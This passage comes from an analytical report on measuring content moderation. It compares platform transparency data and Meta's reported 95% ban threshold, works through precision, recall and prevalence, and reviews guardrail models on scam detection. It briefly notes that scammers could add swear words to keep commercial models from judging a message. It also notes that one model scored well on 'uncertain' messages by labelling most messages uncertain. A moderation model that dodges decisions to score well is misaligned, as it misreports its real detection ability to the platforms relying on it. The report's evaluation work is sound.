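This share can be high even when recall is low, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a platform carries 100 scams. Its software finds 23, users report 2 more, and the other 75 stay up. The software found 23 of the 25 removed scams before users reported them, so the share is 92%, but the platform removed only 25 of the 100 scams, a recall of 25%. If users stopped reporting scams, the share would rise to 100% without any improvement in the software.

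Reporting rates probably also vary by category. The target of an insult knows at once, while the victim of a fake investment may not realise for months. If a platform finds a high share of scams before users report them, that could mean its detection is good or that few people recognise the scams.

TikTok's other figures aren't broken down by category either. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed around 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It also reported that, for the previous half-year, TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions were correct and that regulated goods and mature themes were the main reasons for removal. These figures show that TikTok removes a lot of illicit advertising, but not how much it misses.

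Meta also says that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content people produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. The company counts that content in the hundreds of billions of items, so 0.1% would be hundreds of millions of mistakes. Calculating precision requires the mistakes as a share of removals rather than of all content.

A better measure is prevalence in a sample of what users see, because a sample can include violations that nobody reported. Meta's estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. The company attributes the rise to changes in reviewers' training and procedures, so even this measure depends on how reviewers label content. In the same update, Meta reports only removals for scams and says it is just beginning to share such data.

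Google's Ads Safety Report for 2024 also counts what the company stopped. Google blocked or removed 5.1 billion advertisements and suspended more than 39 million advertiser accounts, about 5 million of them over scams. Most of the suspended accounts had never shown an advertisement. Google identified them from signs such as false payment details, which are not available to a model that reads only the advertisement.

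### A ban at 95% certainty

In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents about scam advertising. According to Reuters, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted fraud with at least 95% certainty. Meta charged likely scammers below that threshold higher ad rates as a penalty.

Suppose Meta's systems estimate that each of 1,000 advertisers has an 80% chance of being a fraudster. If the estimates are accurate, about 800 of them are fraudsters, but a rule that bans advertisers only at 95% certainty would ban none. An outsider would see 800 scammers whom Meta had failed to stop, even though its software had rated each of them a likely fraudster.

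The threshold reflects how a company weighs two kinds of mistake. Let $W$ be the cost of banning an honest advertiser, $L$ the cost of leaving a fraudulent one, and $p$ the probability of fraud. Banning is the cheaper choice when:

$$pL > (1 - p)W, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{W}{W + L}$$

A 95% threshold for banning advertisers makes sense if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster. A company that considered the two errors equally bad would ban at 50%. This simplifies Meta's choice, since it could also charge an advertiser more or remove a single advertisement, but it shows how far the rule favoured advertisers.

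A company may not count victims' losses among its costs. Reuters reported that Meta had projected in one document that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, some $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. According to another document, the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost more than 0.15% of total revenue.

Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view of its work. A spokesman said the 10% estimate was rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam advertisements had fallen by more than half in 18 months.

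A high threshold can be reasonable because a wrongful ban can cut off an honest shop from its customers. Meta's EU figures are consistent with a cautious approach. In the first half of 2025, it withdrew services such as advertising from about 217,000 Facebook and Instagram users for fraud. It made 98% of these withdrawals automatically and reversed 2% after complaints, so it seems to have made few mistakes that it later admitted.

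The Reuters findings are strong evidence that weak enforcement against scams is partly a choice. But they can't explain the low scores on ChineseHarm-Bench, where a model only names a category and no company's revenue depends on the answer.

### Scams that people had already reported

Some scams stay up even after someone reports them. Facebook users who report content can ask for another review if the platform leaves it up. Meta received 1.9 million such requests about ordinary posts and removed content in 10% of cases. It received 306,000 about advertisements and other business content and removed 803 items, or 0.3%.

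The complaints aren't broken down by policy, and people also report advertisements they merely dislike. The difference is still striking, and poor automated detection can't fully explain it, because a user had already reported each item.

GASA's *Appeals Centre Europe Report Points to Gaps in Social Media Scam Moderation* reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes under the DSA, disagreed with 80% of platforms' decisions to leave up potential scams. For hate speech, the figure was 70% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to the news report *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech*. Both figures cover only disputed decisions, so the ten-point difference is weak evidence that platforms moderate scams less well than hate speech.

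Outside specialists also find scams that platforms have missed. Under the DSA, platforms must prioritise reports from organisations called "trusted flaggers". One of them, the Lithuanian centre Debunk.org, says its reports in 2025 led Meta to remove 26,255 Facebook pages linked to fraud, illegal gambling and the impersonation of public authorities. It estimates that these pages had run about 5.9 million advertisements (SecurityBrief UK, *Meta removes nearly 6m scam ads after DSA reports*, 2026). Meta's records would not have included these pages if nobody had looked for them.

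### Seconds for pornography, days for insults

Bluesky publishes its posts and moderation labels, so outsiders can check them. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, studied 10.7 million labels on posts from 2025. They treated labels applied within seconds as a sign of automation and labels applied after hours or days as a sign of human review. Bluesky's transparency report largely confirms the results.

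They also judged for themselves whether about 111 posts with each of nine labels were harmful, but spam was not among the nine:

| Label | Median delay | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1.7 seconds | Not measured |
| Porn | 5.5 seconds | 1.00 |
| Sexual | 6.2 seconds | 0.86 |
| Rude | 8.4 days | 0.51 |
| Threat | 10.8 days | 0.89 |
| Intolerant | 13.0 days | 0.67 |

Bluesky moderates pornography automatically and leaves abuse to human moderators, much as Facebook does. Even so, the researchers agreed with only about half of the "rude" labels. Almost all of those posts were replies, and the researchers saw them without the rest of the conversation, so the moderators may have had good reasons that the researchers couldn't see.

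To estimate recall, Majumdar and colleagues checked 1,000 random posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 0.22. They report 0.12, but their own flagging rates (2.7% by people and 0.6% by Bluesky, with no false alarms) also imply 0.22. Bluesky labelled 6 of the 10 harmful posts of the kinds it labels automatically and none of the other 17, although these numbers are too small to give precise rates.

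Thresholds explain some of the misses. Bluesky sends images to a commercial service that scores them for things such as sexual activity, and fixed rules turn high scores into labels. Singh and colleagues checked 36 harmful posts that the system had missed against rules that Bluesky published in 2024 and may since have changed. In 22 cases, the service had given a relevant score that was below the threshold, and in the other 14 it had given a high score that no rule used.

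The image service also scores pictures for drugs, but the automated labels the researchers tested cover only sexual content, self-harm and graphic images. None of the 13 post labels they analysed is specifically for fraud or drug sales. The closest is "spam", which Bluesky defines as unwanted, repeated or unrelated actions that bother users. That definition might miss a bank impersonator who sends one careful message, and it would include a harmless fan who posts the same link fifty times. Bluesky also labels accounts for impersonation, and did so about 3,200 times in 2025.

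Bluesky applies the spam label to posts and accounts. A label on an account puts a warning on everything it posts. Singh and colleagues counted about 78,000 spam labels on the posts they could retrieve and 114,000 on accounts. Repetition is easier to see across an account than in a single message, which may be why labeling accounts matters more for spam. They also found 7.4 million "porn" labels on posts.

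Nearly all the posts Bluesky labelled as spam were replies, and it applied most of these labels too quickly for a person to have read the post. When Bluesky withdrew a spam label, it typically did so more than six weeks after the post appeared.

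## How should moderation systems be evaluated when categories differ this much?

A useful test shows, for each category, how many violations a system finds and how many permitted posts it wrongly flags. Benchmark averages and platforms' transparency reports rarely give either number for fraud. F1 also depends on the share of posts that are scams, so the same system can score 0.78 on a benchmark and 0.03 on a live feed, where scams are much rarer, without getting worse at telling scams from honest posts.

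### What an average hides

DeepSeek-R1 had the highest macro-F1 on ChineseHarm-Bench without rules, 0.73. Liu and colleagues' category scores show that it scored 0.84 on abuse but 0.53 on fraud. Because fraud is only one of six categories, its low score reduces the average only from 0.77 to 0.73.

A platform that looks only at average scores could adopt a change that makes fraud detection worse. When the researchers added rules to Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompt, its macro-F1, the average across categories, rose from 0.71 to 0.74, but its fraud score fell from 0.63 to 0.51.

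Evaluators should publish precision and recall for every category, along with the full confusion matrix, which shows whether the system labelled missed scams as harmless or put them in a neighbouring category.

Evaluators should also score how well the model detects any violation, whatever category it chooses. A model that often confuses fraud with illicit advertising can score 0.70 on both and still catch every violation. The category still matters because it determines what happens next. Kim and colleagues give warnings and blocking as examples of actions that depend on the type of scam.

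The confusion table needs a column for refusals and unclear answers. Lu and Butler warn that a scammer could stop a commercial model from giving a clear verdict by adding swear words to a message. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 scams, passes 10 and refuses to judge the other 10. Its recall is 0.80 if refusals count as misses, but 0.89 if evaluators leave them out.

### One system at three levels of prevalence

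Suppose a system finds 80% of scams and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If $r$ is its recall, $f$ its false-positive rate and $\theta$ the prevalence of scams, then:

$$F1 = \frac{2r\theta}{(1 + r)\theta + f(1 - \theta)}$$

The table shows what happens when this system checks 100,000 posts:

| Prevalence of scams | Scams found | Other posts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in six | 13,333 | 4,167 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
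| 1% | 800 | 4,950 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 0.1% | 80 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The first row uses the same prevalence as each category in ChineseHarm-Bench. To keep an F1 of 0.78 when only 0.1% of posts are scams, the system would need a false-positive rate of 0.025%, 200 times lower than in the first row.

Differences in prevalence can also create a gap in scores between categories, even when a system recognises both equally well. If 1% of posts are pornographic and 0.1% are scams, a system with the same error rates in both categories could score 0.24 on pornography and 0.03 on fraud. Evaluators should report recall and the false-positive rate, then use the platform's own prevalence to calculate the precision its users would experience.

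Measuring these rates on a live feed is difficult because scams are rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 100,000 posts contains only about 100 scams. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest deals with this problem:

1. Each day, the system draws a random sample in which posts with more views and higher risk scores have a greater chance of selection.
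2. A language model labels the sampled posts using the written policy, and people check some of its labels.
3. The calculation gives each post a weight that corrects for its chance of selection. A post with a 1-in-1,000 chance, for example, gets ten times the weight of an equally viewed post with a 1-in-100 chance.

In three policy areas, sampling posts by both risk scores and views found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone. Pinterest uses these samples to estimate the share of views that go to violating posts. A platform could use the same kind of sample to estimate recall by checking what share of the sampled scams its moderation system had already flagged.

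Even small labelling errors matter at this scale. If the labelling model finds a share $r$ of violations and wrongly labels a share $f$ of permitted posts, the measured prevalence $m$ and the true prevalence $\theta$ are related as follows:

$$m = r\theta + f(1 - \theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{m - f}{r - f}$$

If the true prevalence is 0.1% and the labelling model has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. The platform can correct this with the second formula if it knows the model's error rates. For scams, measuring those rates may require investigators who can see more than the post.

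### Permitted posts that look like violations

A false-positive rate depends on which permitted posts the test includes. The chatbot answers in ChineseHarm-Bench are easy to recognise as harmless, much easier than a genuine message from a courier or a bank.

Suppose 5% of a platform's permitted posts closely resemble scams, and a model wrongly flags 60% of these and 1% of the rest. Its overall false-positive rate is 3.95%, but a test without the lookalikes would measure 1%. A platform relying on that test would expect 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 permitted posts but get 3,950.

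Errors on the covert advertisement dataset suggest how much harder lookalikes can be to classify than other ordinary posts. Zheng and colleagues examined 22 cases in which GPT-4o flagged an ordinary post without enough evidence. Sixteen of those posts were about products, although product posts made up about a quarter of the ordinary posts. If these errors are typical, GPT-4o was nearly eight times as likely to make this mistake on a product post as on another ordinary post.

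Hard negatives should come from the same platform as the violations. Otherwise, a model can learn to recognise the source instead of the scam. They should also include official messages that scammers imitate. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of phone scam detection, describes a real police call about drunk driving that reminds the person to bring identification. An untrained model called it a scam, while a fine-tuned one recognised it as genuine. The study presents this as a single example, not a measured rate.

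Evaluators should report one false alarm rate for randomly chosen permitted posts and another for hard negatives, which are permitted posts that resemble violations. A test made up only of hard negatives would exaggerate how often a system flags permitted posts in general.

Tests should also include difficult violations. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for moderation models, includes a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The statement contains no slur, and a model with few false alarms did not flag it. An abuse test containing only crude insults would miss this weakness and overstate the gap between abuse and fraud moderation.

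### "Cannot tell" as an answer

Annotators needed outside information to classify 29% of the messages in Topcuoglu and colleagues' scam collection. A test that allows only "scam" or "not a scam" forces the model to guess on such messages. A platform could instead check the link, look at the sender's account or pass the message to a reviewer.

Evaluations should allow "cannot tell" as an answer, but they should measure its precision and recall separately so that a model can't score well by avoiding decisions. With a prompt that asked for arguments on both sides, Mistral 7B correctly labelled 97% of the uncertain messages, but it did so by calling most messages uncertain and found only 10% of the scams.

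GPT-4 Turbo, with the same prompt, had the best F1 on uncertain messages, at 0.53. It identified 79% of the messages that annotators had been unable to decide, but these made up only 40% of the messages it labelled uncertain. If a platform sent every message the model labelled uncertain to reviewers, they would spend most of their time on messages that could have been classified from the text.

Removing disputed examples makes a dataset more consistent but also easier to classify. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to label examples for a guardrail model covering finance, medicine and law, and discarded the 4.8% of specialised examples for which no two models chose the same category. Some of those examples may have been ones that a moderator would find difficult.

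### A human score beside the model's

An F1 of 0.55 on fraud is hard to interpret without a human score on the same posts. If reviewers who see only the text score 0.60, the model is close to human performance, and the platform may benefit more from better evidence than from a better model. If they score 0.90, the text contains clues that the model isn't using.

For this comparison, the correct labels should be based on more evidence than the reviewers have. Payment records or victims' reports could establish that a message was a scam, while the reviewers and the model see only the message. If the labels come from the reviewers' opinions, the test measures agreement about what looks like a scam.

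The reviewers should also work independently. Choi and colleagues report almost perfect agreement between financial experts and the combined labels of three language models, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for chatbot responses. But the experts were auditing labels the models had already produced, which may have made them more likely to agree.

Evaluations also need more than one reviewer. Pinterest compares its labelling model with the majority vote of three people, and Dobi and colleagues found that this majority differed measurably from a single review. Evaluators should report the human score for each category, because reviewers may agree about pornography but disagree about scams.

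A human score is not an upper limit on what a model can do. In the study of fake hotel reviews, a simple classifier did far better than the students.

### New scams and extra evidence

Splitting training and test data by date, rather than at random, gives a better estimate of how a system will handle future posts. For abuse, this change alone sharply lowered one trained model's score.

Rewording old examples can't replace collecting new ones. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) used a language model to reword scam conversations, which made the language and style more varied but couldn't introduce new schemes. Some types of scam were also rare in its source data, so evaluators need to seek out examples of them.

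The newest part of the test must include enough examples to distinguish a real decline from chance. If a model finds 80 of 100 new scams, chance could move its recall by about 0.08 in either direction. With 400 scams at the same recall, the margin is about 0.04. Evaluators should apply the same date split to pornography and abuse, because a decline in every category would not explain why fraud scores lower.

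Evaluators should also run each model on the text alone, then add links, comments and account history one at a time. If account history improves the model's score on fraud much more than its score on abuse, missing facts probably explain part of the gap.

Changes in precision and recall also matter, because an overall score can stay nearly the same while the types of error change. When Topcuoglu and colleagues added link checks to Llama 3.1 70B's prompt, micro-F1 rose only from 0.610 to 0.619. But the share of clean messages it recognised rose from 43% to 63%, and the share of scams it missed rose from 8% to 32%. A platform might welcome having fewer clean messages flagged but find the increase in missed scams unacceptable.

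Tests that include the comments on a post need a fixed cutoff, such as one hour or one week after posting, because a model that sees a week of comments has an advantage over one that must decide immediately.

### Thresholds and unequal costs

Two models with nearly the same F1 can suit very different platforms. Choi and colleagues report several measures of error besides F1. These are their results for harmful prompts in finance, medicine and law:

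| Model | F1 | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.711 | 9.3% | 41.8% | 35.5% | 50.6% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive version | 0.705 | 1.3% | 47.5% | 46.0% | 75.6% |
| ExpGuard | 0.933 | 2.4% | 10.5% | 86.2% | 91.3% |

ExpGuard has an advantage because its training data came from largely the same process as the test, so it is more useful to compare Aegis-Guard and Llama Guard 3. Their F1 scores are almost equal, but a platform that can tolerate a false-positive rate of 5% would catch about three-quarters of the harmful prompts with Aegis-Guard and only half with Llama Guard 3.

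The choice between Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard at their default settings depends on how common violations are and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose each model's error rates stay the same on 100,000 posts, of which 1,000 are violations. Llama Guard 3 would miss 418 violations and wrongly flag 9,207 permitted posts, while Aegis-Guard would miss 475 and wrongly flag 1,287. Llama Guard 3 would catch 57 more violations but raise 7,920 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is at least 139 times as harmful as a false alarm.

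That ratio could be reasonable for a scam that takes someone's savings, but not for a mild insult. Platforms should therefore choose a threshold for each category and publish the error rates at that threshold.

Evaluators should also test moderation systems under stricter and looser rules. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 2,000 chatbot prompts into five levels, from harmless to extreme. Its strict setting counts everything above harmless as a violation, while its loose setting counts only the top two levels.

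Qwen3Guard, a guardrail model from Alibaba, had an F1 of 0.83 at the strict setting and 0.67 at the loose one, a relative fall of 19.2%. This happened even though the researchers had chosen a separate threshold for each setting, so they conclude that adjusting the threshold doesn't make such a model reliable when the rules change.

The drop in F1 alone doesn't show that Qwen3Guard got worse at telling violations from permitted prompts, because violations also became rarer. They make up 50% of the prompts at the strict setting but only 25% at the loose one. If a model found 90% of violations and wrongly flagged 26% of permitted prompts at both settings, its F1 would also fall from 0.83 to 0.67.

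High scores at the strict setting can also be misleading. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.667, the same score a model would get by flagging every prompt.

FlexGuard, the researchers' own model, gives each prompt a risk score from 0 to 100, so a platform can move the threshold when its rules change. With thresholds tuned for each setting, its F1 fell only from 0.84 to 0.78. Both models faced the same change in prevalence, so this is good evidence that FlexGuard adapts better. But the test has no separate fraud category, so it doesn't show whether scams are especially sensitive to changes in strictness.

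A threshold based on the consequences of errors, such as banning an advertiser at 95% certainty, makes sense only if the model's probabilities are accurate. Among posts that a model rates as 80% likely to be scams, about 80% should be scams. Choi and colleagues found that the average difference between confidence and accuracy on prompts was 19.7 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 5.4 for ExpGuard.

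Probabilities that are accurate on a balanced test can be wrong on a live feed. Suppose a model correctly gives certain posts an 80% chance of being scams when half of all posts are scams. If scams fall to 1% of posts and nothing else changes, the correct probability for those posts is about 4%. *Safety-Flag* reports the accuracy of models' confidence separately for harmful and harmless items, which helps show where a model is overconfident.

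### Cost, privacy and comparability

The most obvious objection is the amount of labour. Having three people label 6,000 posts requires 18,000 judgements. Ding and colleagues estimate that their annotators could label about 25 items an hour from scratch and about 90 with suggestions from a language model. At those speeds, the work would take 720 hours from scratch or 200 with suggestions. The model's labels matched people's on only 70% of prompts and 63% of responses, so people still had to check its suggestions.

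Platforms can save labour by using three reviewers only for difficult posts, as Zheng and colleagues did for covert advertisements. Pinterest's labelling model cut the cost per label by about 95%. But a labelling model may make the same mistakes as the moderation model it is meant to test, so human reviewers should concentrate on possible scams and on harmless posts that look like violations.

Privacy is harder to solve because account history, which may be some of the best evidence of fraud, also reveals a lot about honest users. Zheng and colleagues left it out for this reason and masked names, phone numbers and faces. They then checked 30 posts and found no remaining personal information. But if one post in fifty still contained some, a random sample of 30 would miss it more than half the time.

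Masking can also remove evidence, since a phone number may connect a message to earlier scams. A platform could instead run the test on its own computers and give outside researchers only the error counts. It could also replace the full history with a few facts, such as the account's age and how many identical messages it has sent. But outsiders would have to trust the platform's data and labels, unless an auditor could inspect them.

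If every platform uses its own posts, rules and dates, their scores cannot be compared. One compromise is to test each model on both a fixed public dataset and a private one that the platform updates regularly. Pinterest records each version of its policies and prompts, and periodically relabels older samples so that it can compare results over time.

DeepSeek-R1 has two very different results on ChineseHarm-Bench, so using the same dataset doesn't guarantee comparable scores. Evaluators should publish the exact prompt, the model version and every answer along with the scores, so that others can find out why results differ.
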